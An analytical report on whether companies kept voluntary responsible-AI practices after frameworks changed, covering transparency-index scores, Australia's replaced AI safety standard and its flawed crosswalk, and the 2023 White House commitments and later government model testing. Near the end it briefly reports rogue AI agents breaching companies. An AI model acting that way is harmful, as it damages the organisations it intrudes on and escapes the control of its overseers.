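### What businesses report

Early surveys mainly identified practices that companies could adopt. IAPP's *Responsible AI Management Report*, based on a survey from early 2023, identified 14 activities that at least some businesses carried out, including risk assessments. *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (Reuel, Connolly and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 1,000 organisations in 20 industries and 19 regions about their measures against risks such as discrimination and unreliable results.

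Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) has the newest comparable figures, from a survey of business leaders run with the consulting firm McKinsey in 2024 and 2025. The share of businesses without any responsible-AI policy fell from 24% to 11%. Average "maturity" rose from 2.0 to 2.3 on a four-point scale, where 2 means the organisation is still integrating its practices and 3 means all the necessary practices are in place. North American companies improved only from 2.1 to 2.2. The most common obstacles were gaps in knowledge (59%), tight budgets (48%) and uncertainty about regulation (41%).

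Thirty-three percent of respondents named the NIST framework as an influence on their responsible-AI practices, while 36% named the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 and 60% named the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law. The NIST figure doesn't measure adoption, because a company could name the framework whether it borrowed one checklist or reorganised its whole review process around it, and another could use the framework's ideas through a consultant without knowing their source.

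The 33% also doesn't show whether use of the framework is growing, because the survey had no figure for it before the 2025 results. President Trump had rescinded the executive order that promoted the framework by then, so the figure does at least show that many companies still paid attention to it after that. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) describes the framework as still widely adopted. The same paper notes that in 2026 Colorado repealed and replaced the AI law that had given the framework legal weight there. Repeating the survey could help show whether companies' interest depended on that law.

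Having a policy is also easier than being ready to act on it. In Gradient Flow's *2025 AI Governance Survey* (2025), a trade survey, 75% of organisations had a policy on using AI but only 54% had a plan for responding to incidents. Just 14% of small companies were familiar with most major standards. The other small companies probably wouldn't notice if a standard were withdrawn. Like the Australian survey's figures, these are self-reported.

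### A repeated audit of AI developers

The Foundation Model Transparency Index comes closer to a before-and-after comparison. University researchers score companies on what they disclose about their *foundation models*, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. They use 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. The indicators cover the resources used to build a model (such as data and computing power), the model itself (including its abilities and risks) and what happens after release (such as how the company enforces its rules for users).

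The index is a measurement tool, but its list of indicators also works much like a voluntary framework, because the researchers publish the list and ask companies to meet it but cannot require them to. They rewrote the list for the third edition, so the index also shows what happened to companies' scores when the recommended disclosures changed.

The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), scored ten developers using public information gathered by the research team. The average was 37 out of 100. For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), the team kept the same 100 indicators but asked developers to submit their own reports. Fourteen did, and the average rose to 58. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies, and the average fell to 41.

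Much of the 2024 rise came from the new method. Companies could use their reports to publish information they had never released before, and they each did so for an average of 16.6 indicators. Some of these disclosures were substantial, such as the amount of computing power behind a model. Others were simple clarifications, such as a statement that the company had used no human labour to create its training data.

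These are the scores of the nine companies that appeared in both 2024 and 2025:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2024–25 | Who prepared the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | +31 | Company |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | +16 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | −9 | Company |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | −5 | Index team |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | −6 | Company |
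| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | −2 | Company |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | −14 | Company |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | −29 | Company |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | −37 | Index team |

Among the six companies that appeared in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI had the highest scores in 2023 and the lowest in 2025. The average for the six rose from 36 in 2023 to 54 in 2024, then fell to 43 in 2025, so as a group they kept some of the gain.

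### Why the scores fell

Most of the 17-point fall in the overall average came from a change in which companies the team scored. The nine companies in the table averaged 55 in 2024 and 49 in 2025, a fall of about 6 points. The other 11 points or so came from high-scoring developers leaving the index and four low-scoring ones joining (DeepSeek with 32, Alibaba with 26, and xAI and Midjourney with 14 each). That part of the fall is not evidence that any company became less open.

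The way the reports were prepared also changed. All nine companies wrote their own in 2024, but the index team had to prepare the 2025 reports for Anthropic and Mistral. Among all companies in the third edition, those that wrote their own reports averaged 54 and the others averaged 25. The average for the seven companies in the table that wrote their own reports in both years fell only from 56 to 54, but some individual scores changed much more, with IBM gaining 31 points and Meta losing 29.

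Most of the indicators also changed, although the total stayed at 100. Only 9 carried over exactly, 55 were new, and the team derived the other 36 by modifying, splitting or merging old ones. Some became harder to satisfy. Under the old list, a company earned a point for clearly describing several things its model could do. Under the new list, it had to name the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have. Other indicators became easier. Companies now had to name only their five largest sources of each type of data, and they could earn a point for explaining that a supplier held the information they lacked.

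The new list could therefore account for the small falls at Amazon, Anthropic, Google and AI21 Labs. It is a less convincing explanation for Meta's, because IBM and Writer improved considerably on the same list. The strongest evidence that some disclosures really lapsed comes from comparing companies' answers on the same subject, as Wan and colleagues did:

| Company | Subject | Disclosed in 2024 | Disclosed in 2025 |
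|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | Size of training data | 1.2 trillion tokens (pieces of text) | Nothing |
| OpenAI | Provider of computing power | Microsoft Azure | Nothing |
| Meta | Hardware used for training | Type and number of chips | Type of chip and total hours, but no number |
| Mistral | Public release of the model itself | Yes, for Mistral 7B | No, for Medium 3 |

Meta also published no technical report for its Llama 4 model, although its Llama 2 report had listed the kinds of harmful content the company tried to prevent. These examples show that part of the fall was real, but not how much, because they are a selection rather than a total for all nine unchanged indicators.

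The editions also score different models, because each one covers a company's flagship at the time. Mistral did not withdraw Mistral 7B when it kept Medium 3 closed, but it stopped making the same disclosure for each new flagship. This is probably the most common way for a practice to end at a company that releases models every few months, since nobody has to announce anything or delete a page.

To explain these losses, Wan and colleagues point to copyright lawsuits, which discourage companies from describing their training data, and to competition, which discourages them from describing their computing power. Those pressures would have existed even if all the government guidance had stayed in place, and nothing in the index links the losses to its withdrawal.

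Developers also became less willing to take part. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 74% of the developers contacted in 2024 agreed to submit reports, compared with 30% in 2025. The 2025 group was larger and included several companies that had never taken part, so it is fairer to look only at the 14 developers that reported in 2024. The index team contacted at least 11 of them again, and seven submitted another report, at most 64% of those contacted. Anthropic, Mistral, Microsoft and Stability AI did not submit one, although Anthropic discussed its scores with the team at length.

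### Does public disclosure understate practice?

Like the White House scores, the index may miss things that companies do but don't publish, and it provides good evidence of this problem. After the team sent out its first scores in 2025, companies clarified, corrected or added information on 19 indicators on average, and their scores rose by nearly 10 points. Most of the information about how companies built their models was also hard for outsiders to find. For 59% of the indicators on that subject, only companies that wrote their own reports earned any points.

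Companies sometimes openly withhold information. Google declined to disclose how much computation it used to train its model, saying this could help competitors and bad actors. Stanford HAI reports that leading developers run internal tests for harmful behaviour but rarely publish benchmark results that outsiders could compare.

Companies can have security measures in place that they disclose only when asked. When Wang and colleagues scored companies on the White House commitments, they found nothing public from most signatories about how they protected their models from theft. By 2025, eight of the 13 companies in the index had disclosed such measures. Wan and colleagues attribute the better result to disclosures that the index prompted, so it does not necessarily mean that companies had only just started to secure their models.

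Still, the companies that didn't write their own reports probably weren't all doing good work that they left unpublished. Wan and colleagues picked out six indicators that depend on inherently public information, such as a list of changes to the model, so writing a report would help a company little on them. Companies that wrote their own reports met 4.6 of the six on average, and the others met 3.5. That gap is much smaller than the one in the full scores, which suggests that the index team did miss unpublished information. But the remaining gap suggests that the companies without their own reports were also somewhat less open, even where the team could see the relevant information.

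The index can also overstate what a company does. A company earns a point for describing how it enforces its rules for users, even if its staff enforce them inconsistently, because the index team checks whether the description is specific enough, not how the rules are enforced.

Whether a missing report shows that a company isn't following guidance depends on what the guidance recommends. A company can test a model for dangerous abilities without publishing anything, so a missing report on testing proves very little. But if the guidance recommends telling the public how much energy the training used, the company has to publish the figure to follow it. AI21 Labs published estimates of its energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, though it may well have kept measuring both.

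## What happened in Australia after the Voluntary AI Safety Standard was replaced?

Nobody has published data showing whether Australian companies kept up the practices in the Voluntary AI Safety Standard after the government replaced it in October 2025. The government carried most of those practices into the new guidance, so a company that kept following the standard would usually be following the new guidance too. Australia is still a useful case because an official document maps the old standard to the new guidance, and a survey measured many of the practices about six months before the change.

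| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March–April 2024 | Companies answer the 2024 Responsible AI Index survey |
| 5 September 2024 | The government publishes the standard, with ten guardrails |
| April–May 2025 | Companies answer the 2025 survey |
| August 2025 | The survey's publisher releases the results and an online self-assessment tool |
| 21 October 2025 | The government publishes the Guidance for AI Adoption, with six practices |
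| December 2025 | The standard's web page still says that the new guidance "evolves" the standard |
| 2026 | The government presents the same six as "Essential AI practices" on ai.gov.au and marks the standard as no longer in use |

### Why the government changed the text

The first version of the standard focused on deployers, the organisations that use AI to provide a product or service. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources promised more technical guidance for AI developers in the next version, which the National AI Centre began writing in late 2024.

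During the consultation, specialists told the National AI Centre that the standard was a useful benchmark for their own procedures. Most businesses wanted something shorter and easier to act on, and some asked for more help with buying AI systems and labelling AI-generated content. In July 2025 the centre brought in Gradient Institute, a Sydney research organisation, to help write the new guidance. Gradient reports that small and medium-sized businesses often had to improvise.

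The new guidance consists of a short "Foundations" guide for smaller organisations and detailed "Implementation practices" for specialists. Maddocks described it as more accessible. Allens' *Governance doesn't stand still* (2025), a law firm's Q&A, explained that companies need not implement everything at once. To "completely adopt" the old standard, a company had to adopt all ten guardrails. A company that has carried out half of the new practices may therefore be using the guidance as intended, although it would have fallen well short of the old standard.

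The names kept changing after that. The head of the National AI Centre called the six practices "AI6" in a launch video, and in 2026 they became the Centre's *Essential AI practices*. The detailed document, formerly "Implementation practices", is now called "implementation guidance" but is still dated October 2025. A company that says its AI policy is based on guidance with any of these names probably means the same six practices.

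### What the crosswalk shows

The National AI Centre states that it integrated every practice from the standard into the detailed guidance. Numbered actions fell from 116 to 74, but the actual cut was smaller than that suggests because many of the new items have several lettered parts. The crosswalk matches each of the 116 old actions to a part of the new guidance. Comparing the old and new wording shows that the government kept most of the actions, often by merging several into one, but weakened some and left out at least two.

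The new text keeps almost all of guardrail 9, which covers record-keeping. The table gives the closest match in the new text, which is not always the item listed in the crosswalk.

| Guardrail 9: old action | Closest new item | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 9.1.1 Keep an inventory of AI systems | 4.1.1 | Now called an AI register |
| 9.2.1 Record each system's goals and review them against the company's strategy | 4.1.1 | The register has goals and review dates, but no review against strategy |
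| 9.2.2 Record each system's scope and what responsible use looks like | 2.1.4 | Foreseeable misuse added, responsible use dropped |
| 9.2.3 Document how the company manages the risks | 3.2.2, 3.3.1 | Kept |
| 9.2.4 Obtain technical details from the supplier | 4.3.1 | Kept |
| 9.2.5 Document tests and ask the supplier for its results | 5.1.3, 5.1.4 | Kept |
| 9.2.6 Document who is accountable and how people control the system | 1.1.1, 5.2.5 | Split between two practices |
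| 9.2.7 Keep enough detail for outside assessment | 4.1.1 | Kept, without the mention of mandatory guardrails |

A company that kept an AI inventory under the standard could continue using it with little change under the new guidance, which calls it a register. Both documents list eleven things to record, and ten are nearly the same. The other changed from "technical specifications" to the system's origin, fine-tuning and updates.

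Guardrail 5, on human control, is harder to follow through the change:

| Guardrail 5: old action | Closest new item | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1.1 Make a competent person accountable for each system | 1.1.1, 1.1.2 | Kept |
| 5.1.2 Give that person the authority to intervene | 1.1.2 | Shortened to defining the person's authority |
| 5.1.3 Set competency, oversight and intervention requirements before use | 5.2.5 | Narrowed to monitoring and oversight |
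| 5.1.4 Set monitoring requirements before use | 5.2.5 | Merged with the previous action |
| 5.1.5 Give each stage of the work to the best-suited team | 1.1.1 | Merged into a general item on accountability |
| 5.1.6 Make someone accountable for overseeing other firms' systems | 1.1.1 | Merged into the same item |
| 5.1.7 Train the people who use each system | 6.1.4 | Kept |
| 5.1.8 Train the people who operate and monitor each system | 1.3.2, 6.1.4 | Kept |

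The crosswalk maps six of these eight actions to the new practice on accountability and two to the one on testing. It maps none to "Maintain human control", another of the six new practices, so a researcher who matched the two texts by their headings would look for guardrail 5 in the wrong place. Much of the human-control practice is new, including a section on decommissioning, which covers when to shut a system down, what to do with its data and how to keep essential services running without it.

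The government weakened the advice on audits. Under the standard, a system's own development team was not supposed to lead its audit, and auditors were supposed to write a report for the people accountable for the system. The corresponding item in the new guidance only recommends deciding whether a system needs regular audits and conducting them when required. A company could let the developers of its stock-ordering tool audit their own work and still follow that item. The new guidance does recommend an independent review of testing for general-purpose AI and for uses that need extra care.

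Guardrail 10 lost detail on fairness. Three of its actions were to define the company's responsibility for diversity, inclusion and fairness, set goals for them, and make leaders responsible for preventing bias. The crosswalk maps all three to a single item, which recommends documenting and communicating a commitment. A company could drop its goals, keep a written commitment and still match the new wording.

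The standard recommended that businesses deploying general-purpose AI, such as a shop with a chatbot, do *red teaming*, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The new guidance recommends it to the developers of such systems instead. If the shop stopped its own red teaming, it would depart from the standard but not from the new guidance.

The two actions that disappeared concern version control and security for documents, and auditable logs of how the company monitors each system. For both, the crosswalk refers readers to an introductory section on documentation and record-keeping, but the guidance has no such section.

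Eight other entries in the crosswalk lead only to item numbers that do not exist, so ten of the 116 do not lead to any actual item. Some of the rest lead to the wrong subject. For example, old actions on staff training lead to items about supply-chain responsibility, and an old action on supply-chain responsibility leads to staff training. Someone probably prepared the crosswalk for an earlier draft in which those two sections were in the opposite order.

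The 2026 edition repeats these errors and adds another. It misnumbers the items under heading 4.2, so none of the twelve crosswalk entries for guardrail 6, which covers telling people about AI use, leads to a correctly numbered item. Allens had recommended the crosswalk to companies that had already built their governance on the standard. These companies can still find the right passages by reading the guidance, but any that used the crosswalk to convert compliance records automatically would file some practices under the wrong heading and lose others.

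The crosswalk also covers only numbered actions, so it leaves out the boxes at the end of nine of the ten guardrails, which gave advice on buying AI from suppliers. The detailed guidance has no such boxes, although it still recommends putting the necessary information into contracts. People consulted had asked for more advice on buying AI.

The additions include reporting serious incidents to regulators or the public and, for developers of general-purpose AI, testing for dangerous abilities. In October 2025, the guidance referred readers to a "forthcoming" document on labelling AI-generated content, and the 2026 edition links to the finished document. In *Most Australian AI has no safety net*, Fifth Quadrant, the research company behind the Responsible AI Index, calls the new guidance more prescriptive than the standard. That fairly describes the material for developers and the material on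 shutting systems down, but not the items on audits or fairness goals.

### The proposed mandatory guardrails

Some companies may have adopted the standard to prepare for a law. The government proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses of AI when it published the standard. According to *Australia*, a briefing by the law firm Baker McKenzie, the first nine mandatory guardrails were identical in form to the first nine voluntary ones. The tenth would have required *conformity assessments*, which check that a system meets the rules, in place of the voluntary guardrail on engaging with the people an AI system affects.

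The department wrote that the standard set expectations for future legislation, and it told companies that their records might be used in later conformity assessments. A company that expected a law could save work by starting early.

The government had not turned the proposal into a general law by 2026. It released a National AI Plan in December 2025, which the consulting firm EY calls "more a letter of intent than a comprehensive strategy". The law firm Sibenco says that later proposals, for data-centre standards and a new Office of AI, do not yet create a comprehensive framework for AI developers, deployers or high-risk uses. Sibenco says the Essential AI practices are still the main guidance on responsible governance.

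The 2025 guidance leaves out the mandatory guardrails, although it still recommends a register detailed enough for "future conformance assessments". Companies that adopted practices mainly to prepare for the proposed law now have less reason to keep them. The law stalled at about the same time as the voluntary standard was replaced, so if companies have dropped any of these practices since 2025, the cause could be the stalled law rather than the replacement.

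The National AI Centre notes that privacy-law provisions on transparency for some automated decisions take effect on 10 December 2026. After that date, a company that tells customers when AI helps to decide their applications may be doing so because the law requires it, rather than because it still follows voluntary guidance.

### The Responsible AI Index

The best measurements of practice come from the Responsible AI Index, an online survey of people who make decisions about AI at organisations that have at least 20 employees and use AI or are introducing it. Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2024* (2024) surveyed 413 decision makers about 38 practices, and Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025) surveyed 418 about 45.

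An organisation earns two points for each practice it has implemented and one for each that it plans to implement. Fifth Quadrant groups the practices under five headings, such as fairness and transparency, and rescales each heading to 20 points:

**score = sum over the five headings of 20 × (points earned ÷ points available)**

Because plans earn half marks, an organisation that planned all 45 practices and had implemented none would score 50 out of 100, placing it in the second-highest of the four groups, which Fifth Quadrant calls "Implementing". An organisation that abandoned a practice but said it planned to resume it would lose only half the credit. The rescaling also gives some practices more weight than others. In 2025 a fairness practice was worth about 2.9 points of the final score and an accountability practice about 1.5, because the fairness list was shorter.

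The average score was 44 in 2024 and 43 in 2025. The score includes plans, so the number of practices implemented is easier to interpret. Fifth Quadrant's averages for the four groups imply that organisations had implemented an average of about 12 of the 38 practices in 2024 and about 14 of the 45 in 2025. That is 32% of the list in both years, so organisations reported more practices largely because the survey asked about more.

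The 2025 results were slightly more spread out. The share of organisations in the highest group rose from 8% to 12%, while the share in the group below it fell from 28% to 23%. When the National AI Centre explained why it had replaced the standard, it cited the rise in the highest group as progress but did not mention the lower average.

None of this evidence shows what companies did after the standard was replaced. The 2025 survey closed on 5 May, more than five months before the new guidance came out. The 2024 survey closed before the standard existed, so comparing the two might indicate whether companies adopted it. But even that comparison is difficult because Fifth Quadrant added practices and changed others to match the standard's guardrails.

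### The later self-assessment

Fifth Quadrant also turned the 2025 index into an online tool with which any organisation could score itself. Nearly 250 organisations did so, and their average was 44. Fifth Quadrant argues that two results within a point of each other suggest a fair reading of the national picture. The spread of scores makes this less convincing:

| | 2024 survey | 2025 survey | Self-assessment |
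|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 413 | 418 | Nearly 250 |
| Average score | 44 | 43 | 44 |
| Lowest group (0–24) | 16% | 17% | 31% |
| Two middle groups (25–69) | 76% | 71% | 48% |
| Highest group (70–100) | 8% | 12% | 21% |

The self-assessment had nearly twice the survey's share of organisations with very high scores and with very low scores. Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. Fifth Quadrant recruited the survey respondents through a business panel, whereas the other organisations chose to use the self-assessment tool themselves. Companies that were proud of their AI governance may have wanted confirmation, and companies that had barely started may have wanted advice. Those in between had less reason to take part. The two averages could then agree by coincidence, because the extra high scores would cancel out the extra low ones.

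The rates for individual practices also differ. Fifth Quadrant has published figures for several practices that appeared in the 2024 survey too:

| Practice | 2024 survey | Self-assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Engaged business leaders on responsible AI | 25% | 53% |
| Monitored industry standards | 33% | 47% |
| Reviewed best practice worldwide | 24% | 46% |
| Set up an AI risk or governance committee | 26% | 45% |
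| Used tools to reduce bias | 28% | 36% |
| Reviewed training data and algorithms for bias | 35% | 32% |
| Adapted oversight to self-learning or autonomous systems | 23% | 17% |

Fifth Quadrant finds a gap within the self-assessment between setting up committees and doing the harder technical work. Only 20% of organisations had robust processes for detecting problems such as a system's performance drifting after launch. The fall from 23% to 17% in the table does not mean that any company stopped adapting its oversight, because the table compares two different sets of organisations.

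Some or all of the answers could also come from before the government replaced the standard. Fifth Quadrant's *Turning Responsible AI into Practice* (2025) announced the tool on 27 August 2025, eight weeks before the replacement, and the company has not said when the organisations completed it. The company has also relabelled its measuring instrument. It described the tool as aligned with the standard at launch, and now describes the index as aligned with the new guidance.

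Both the sponsor and the publisher have an interest in the results. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources sponsored the 2024 and 2025 indexes through the National AI Centre, which also wrote the guidance. The publisher, Fifth Quadrant, ends its article about the missing "safety net" by inviting readers to look at its own work helping organisations "move from commitment to control", and a finding that most companies lack controls could bring it clients. These interests don't make the figures wrong, and the lower average didn't make the sponsor look good.

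### Data from after October 2025

Fifth Quadrant's *The Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025) still presents the 2025 edition as the latest, so there appears to be no 2026 edition to fill the gap in the evidence. The government's National AI Centre also has an interactive dashboard, *Responsible AI practices*, which shows which practices are most common among small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and where gaps remain. The dashboard's introduction gives no collection dates, and an overall rate for SMEs would not show whether individual firms had kept their practices.

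The 2025 survey could still serve as a baseline. Its 418 organisations reported roughly 6,000 implemented practices shortly before the replacement. If Fifth Quadrant asked the same organisations the same questions again, it could calculate the share of those practices that had continued. Most of the practices also appear in the new guidance, so a high share would be unsurprising and would not show whether companies were following the old text or the new one. Researchers would learn more by asking about the parts that the government weakened or dropped, such as whether a company still keeps auditable monitoring logs or still bars developers from leading audits of their own systems.

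## Did companies keep their White House commitments after the administration changed?

Companies continued some of the work, and government testing of new models spread after January 2025. By 2026, however, companies had stronger reasons to allow this testing than a promise to a former president. There is less evidence on the other commitments. The only comprehensive scoring of the signatories used information up to 31 December 2024, three weeks before President Trump took office. It provides a well-timed baseline, but nobody has published a comparable later one.

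### What the companies promised

The eight commitments first appeared in July 2023, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In shortened form, the companies promised to:

1. test new models for dangers, using both their own staff and outside experts;
2. share information about risks with other companies and with governments;
3. protect unreleased *model weights*, the numbers a model learns in training, from hackers and insiders;
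4. reward outsiders who find and report problems;
5. help users to tell when audio or images come from AI;
6. publish reports on what their models can do, where they fail and how people should use them;
7. prioritise research on harm to society, including bias and loss of privacy;
8. develop advanced AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

The companies joined in three rounds, and the White House changed the scope between the first two:

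| Joined | Companies | Models covered |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Those more powerful than the "current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples |
| September 2023 | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | Those more powerful than the company's own most advanced model |

Apple joined alone in July 2024, after it launched its Apple Intelligence product.

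Under the July wording, a company did not have to test or report on a new model that was weaker than GPT-4. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), closed this gap by comparing each new model with the same company's previous best. But it was looser in other ways. Companies had to consider the listed dangers, such as help with biological weapons, only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", so a company selling a model for summarising invoices could reasonably skip the biology tests.

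Neither text explains what "current" means. If the July signatories meant the frontier of July 2023, the pledge covers almost every flagship model they have released since. If they meant the frontier on the day of each release, it doesn't cover even a new flagship unless that model beats every rival. Anyone who accuses a company of breaking the pledge first has to choose between these readings.

In both texts, the companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, so neither the change of president nor the rescission of Biden's executive order ended them. But nobody enforced them. The Biden administration had called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations and had set up no way to monitor the signatories.

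### Where the signatories stood in December 2024

Wang and colleagues scored the 16 signatories on 30 indicators, and the average company met 53% of them. OpenAI met 25, or 83%, and Apple met four, or 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they earned 8 of the 48 available points, or 17%, and 11 companies earned none.

A zero means only that the researchers found too little public evidence, and a company that guards its model weights closely has an obvious reason not to publish how it does so. Some companies may also have scored zero without breaking their pledge. For example, only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for testing against every listed danger, but the companies that signed in September had promised to consider only the relevant ones.

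Some of the points are just as hard to interpret. Half of the signatories made no audio or image models, so they had nothing to label and got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images. Membership of a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute earned all 16 a point for joining a forum to share information. Meta could have kept that point for years without sharing anything with another company. Only seven companies earned a separate point for forums that actually share information about risks.

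It is also unclear how much of this behaviour the pledge caused, because there are no scores from before July 2023. Every company reported what its models could do, which it would have done anyway to attract customers. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The forum may have helped its members keep their promises, since part of its published technical work is meant to help with that. Alternatively, the companies with the largest safety teams may have been the most likely both to join the forum and to do well on the pledge.

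Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, about six months after signing a pledge, what they did for each commitment and what they changed because of the pledge. If the 2023 signatories had done this, their reports would describe their early 2024 practices in their own words, and a researcher could now go through those practices one by one.

### The missing pledge on Anthropic's website

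Anthropic did publish something similar, but for all its pledges together. Swift (2024), in *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue*, counted 72 promises the company had made over 16 months. The version of the hub dated 19 November 2024 ends with a list of eight agreements, with the 2023 White House commitments fourth.

The Midas Project noticed that the commitments had disappeared from this page by early March 2025. The deleted promises included sharing information about AI risks and researching bias and discrimination, according to People of Color in Tech. The removal could seem politically motivated because the new administration had just ordered agencies to promote AI "free from ideological bias", and several technology companies were removing language about diversity from their websites.

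But Anthropic had left up another Biden-era pledge, on image-based sexual abuse, which it would presumably also have deleted if it had wanted to remove everything linked to Biden. Co-founder Jack Clark said the change had "caused some confusion" and that the company was working on a fix. By 28 August 2025, Anthropic again listed the 2023 commitments in fourth place.

The restored entry shows little about Anthropic's conduct. In November 2024 and August 2025, Anthropic named the 2023 White House commitments only in the list at the end, not among the related pledges under any description of its work. It still did not name them under any description in July 2026, though it had by then added newer frameworks such as the Trusted Tech Alliance. A reader therefore can't tell which practices Anthropic would have reconsidered if it had dropped the White House pledge.

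The descriptions of the work are more useful. All three versions mention research on discriminatory outputs, one of the subjects that had seemed to disappear in March 2025. Readers can also use them to roughly compare what Anthropic said about testing, safety reports, bug bounties and watermarks over 20 months.

### Testing by the government

The pledge committed companies to outside testing and to sharing information about risks with governments. They could do both by letting government scientists examine a model before its release, but the pledge did not require them to give the government their models.

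In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding that gave the U.S. AI Safety Institute access to major new models for testing before and after their release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute also planned to suggest safety improvements. NIST said the tests would build on the executive order and the voluntary commitments. Among the companies that made those commitments, Wang and colleagues gave only Anthropic and OpenAI a point for sharing information with the government.

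Five months later the executive order had been revoked, and the following June the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic named the institute as an outside tester in November 2024 and continued to name it, as CAISI, in August 2025 and July 2026. Its wording changed from "we work with" to "we have worked with", and the later wording would still be true if the tests had stopped.

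In 2025 the White House was not pressing companies to be cautious. That February, Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. If Anthropic and OpenAI kept submitting models to government testers that year, the older promises explain it better than they would explain submissions in 2026. But the signed memoranda explain it more directly than the pledge does, and both companies had business reasons to stay on good terms with the testers.

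In May 2026 NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had signed agreements too. This table shows how poorly government testing matches the 2023 pledge. It covers those five companies and two others that signed the White House's new accord in September 2026:

| Company | Joined the 2023 pledge | CAISI agreement announced | Signed the 2026 accord |
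|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2023 | August 2024 | Yes |
| OpenAI | July 2023 | August 2024 | Yes |
| Google | July 2023 | May 2026 | Yes |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | May 2026 | No |
| xAI | No | May 2026 | Yes |
| Meta | July 2023 | In neither announcement | Yes |
| Nvidia | September 2023 | In neither announcement | Yes |

xAI agreed to tests without ever having joined the pledge. Google and Microsoft had joined it in the first round, but nearly three years passed before NIST announced their agreements. The pledge was therefore neither necessary for a testing agreement nor enough to produce one quickly.

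By then CAISI had also renegotiated the older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* identifies these as the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Some of this may be relabelling, with the same laboratories still sending models to the same government body. But CAISI is instructed to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyber-attacks and biological weapons, whereas the 2023 pledge also named bias and discrimination. Tests for those two could have lapsed while the overall testing programme grew.

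### The 2026 framework for early access

The administration's attitude had shifted by May 2026, which Platformer attributes to a new frontier model that led officials to reconsider their view of AI's dangers. In early June, President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, 2026). Participation was voluntary, and the government had no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

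The government had other ways to block a model. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The company restored them on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the resulting system de facto licensing, even though the June order disclaims any licensing requirement.

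After that, a developer deciding whether to offer early access had to consider what might happen if it refused. Breaking a 2023 promise carried no penalty, but a forced withdrawal meant losing weeks of revenue from a company's best products. The episode can't explain all of the companies' cooperation, since all five had agreed to testing by May. But it makes later cooperation much weaker evidence that companies were still keeping the 2023 pledge.

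An official said in August that the administration had finished the framework for these reviews (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the framework tests how well models can hack and that it came weeks after rogue AI agents breached companies. Those breaches are a more immediate reason for testing than anything in the 2023 pledge, although the pledge did list hacking among the dangers to examine.

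The government did not publish the framework. Sherri Wang reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026) that the government had not disclosed which measurements it would use or when companies would start. The text was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In October, Conner listed open questions, including which models the framework covers and whether companies that follow it may still share models with foreign governments.

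Under the 2024 agreements, the American institute was to work closely with its British counterpart when it gave feedback to Anthropic and OpenAI, and Anthropic still named the British institute as a tester in July 2026. If the framework restricted sharing with the British institute, a company that complied with the framework's testing could lapse in its testing with the British.

The 2023 text lists biological and chemical dangers, hacking, control of physical equipment, self-replication and bias as risks for companies to examine. Because the new text is secret, outsiders also can't tell which of these the government's tests still cover. Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, points out that the confidential process could influence how companies develop advanced AI. It could therefore change practices that began under the pledge, and outsiders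 couldn't trace the cause.

### Safety reports

Public reporting should be the easiest commitment to track over time, because keeping it requires a company to publish something. The signatories promised a report on every significant new model within the pledge's scope, covering safety tests, important limitations, and effects on fairness and bias.

The companies did not promise to publish a report by any particular date. A report that appears a month after the model may be of little use to people who have already been using the model, but it does not clearly break the pledge. A missing report is harder to excuse, unless the company considers the model too weak or not significant enough for the pledge to cover.

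The lack of a technical report for Meta's Llama 4 in 2025 doesn't prove that Meta broke its commitment, because the pledge doesn't specify a format and a shorter document could cover the required subjects. To find out, a researcher would have to check each promised item against everything Meta published about the model.

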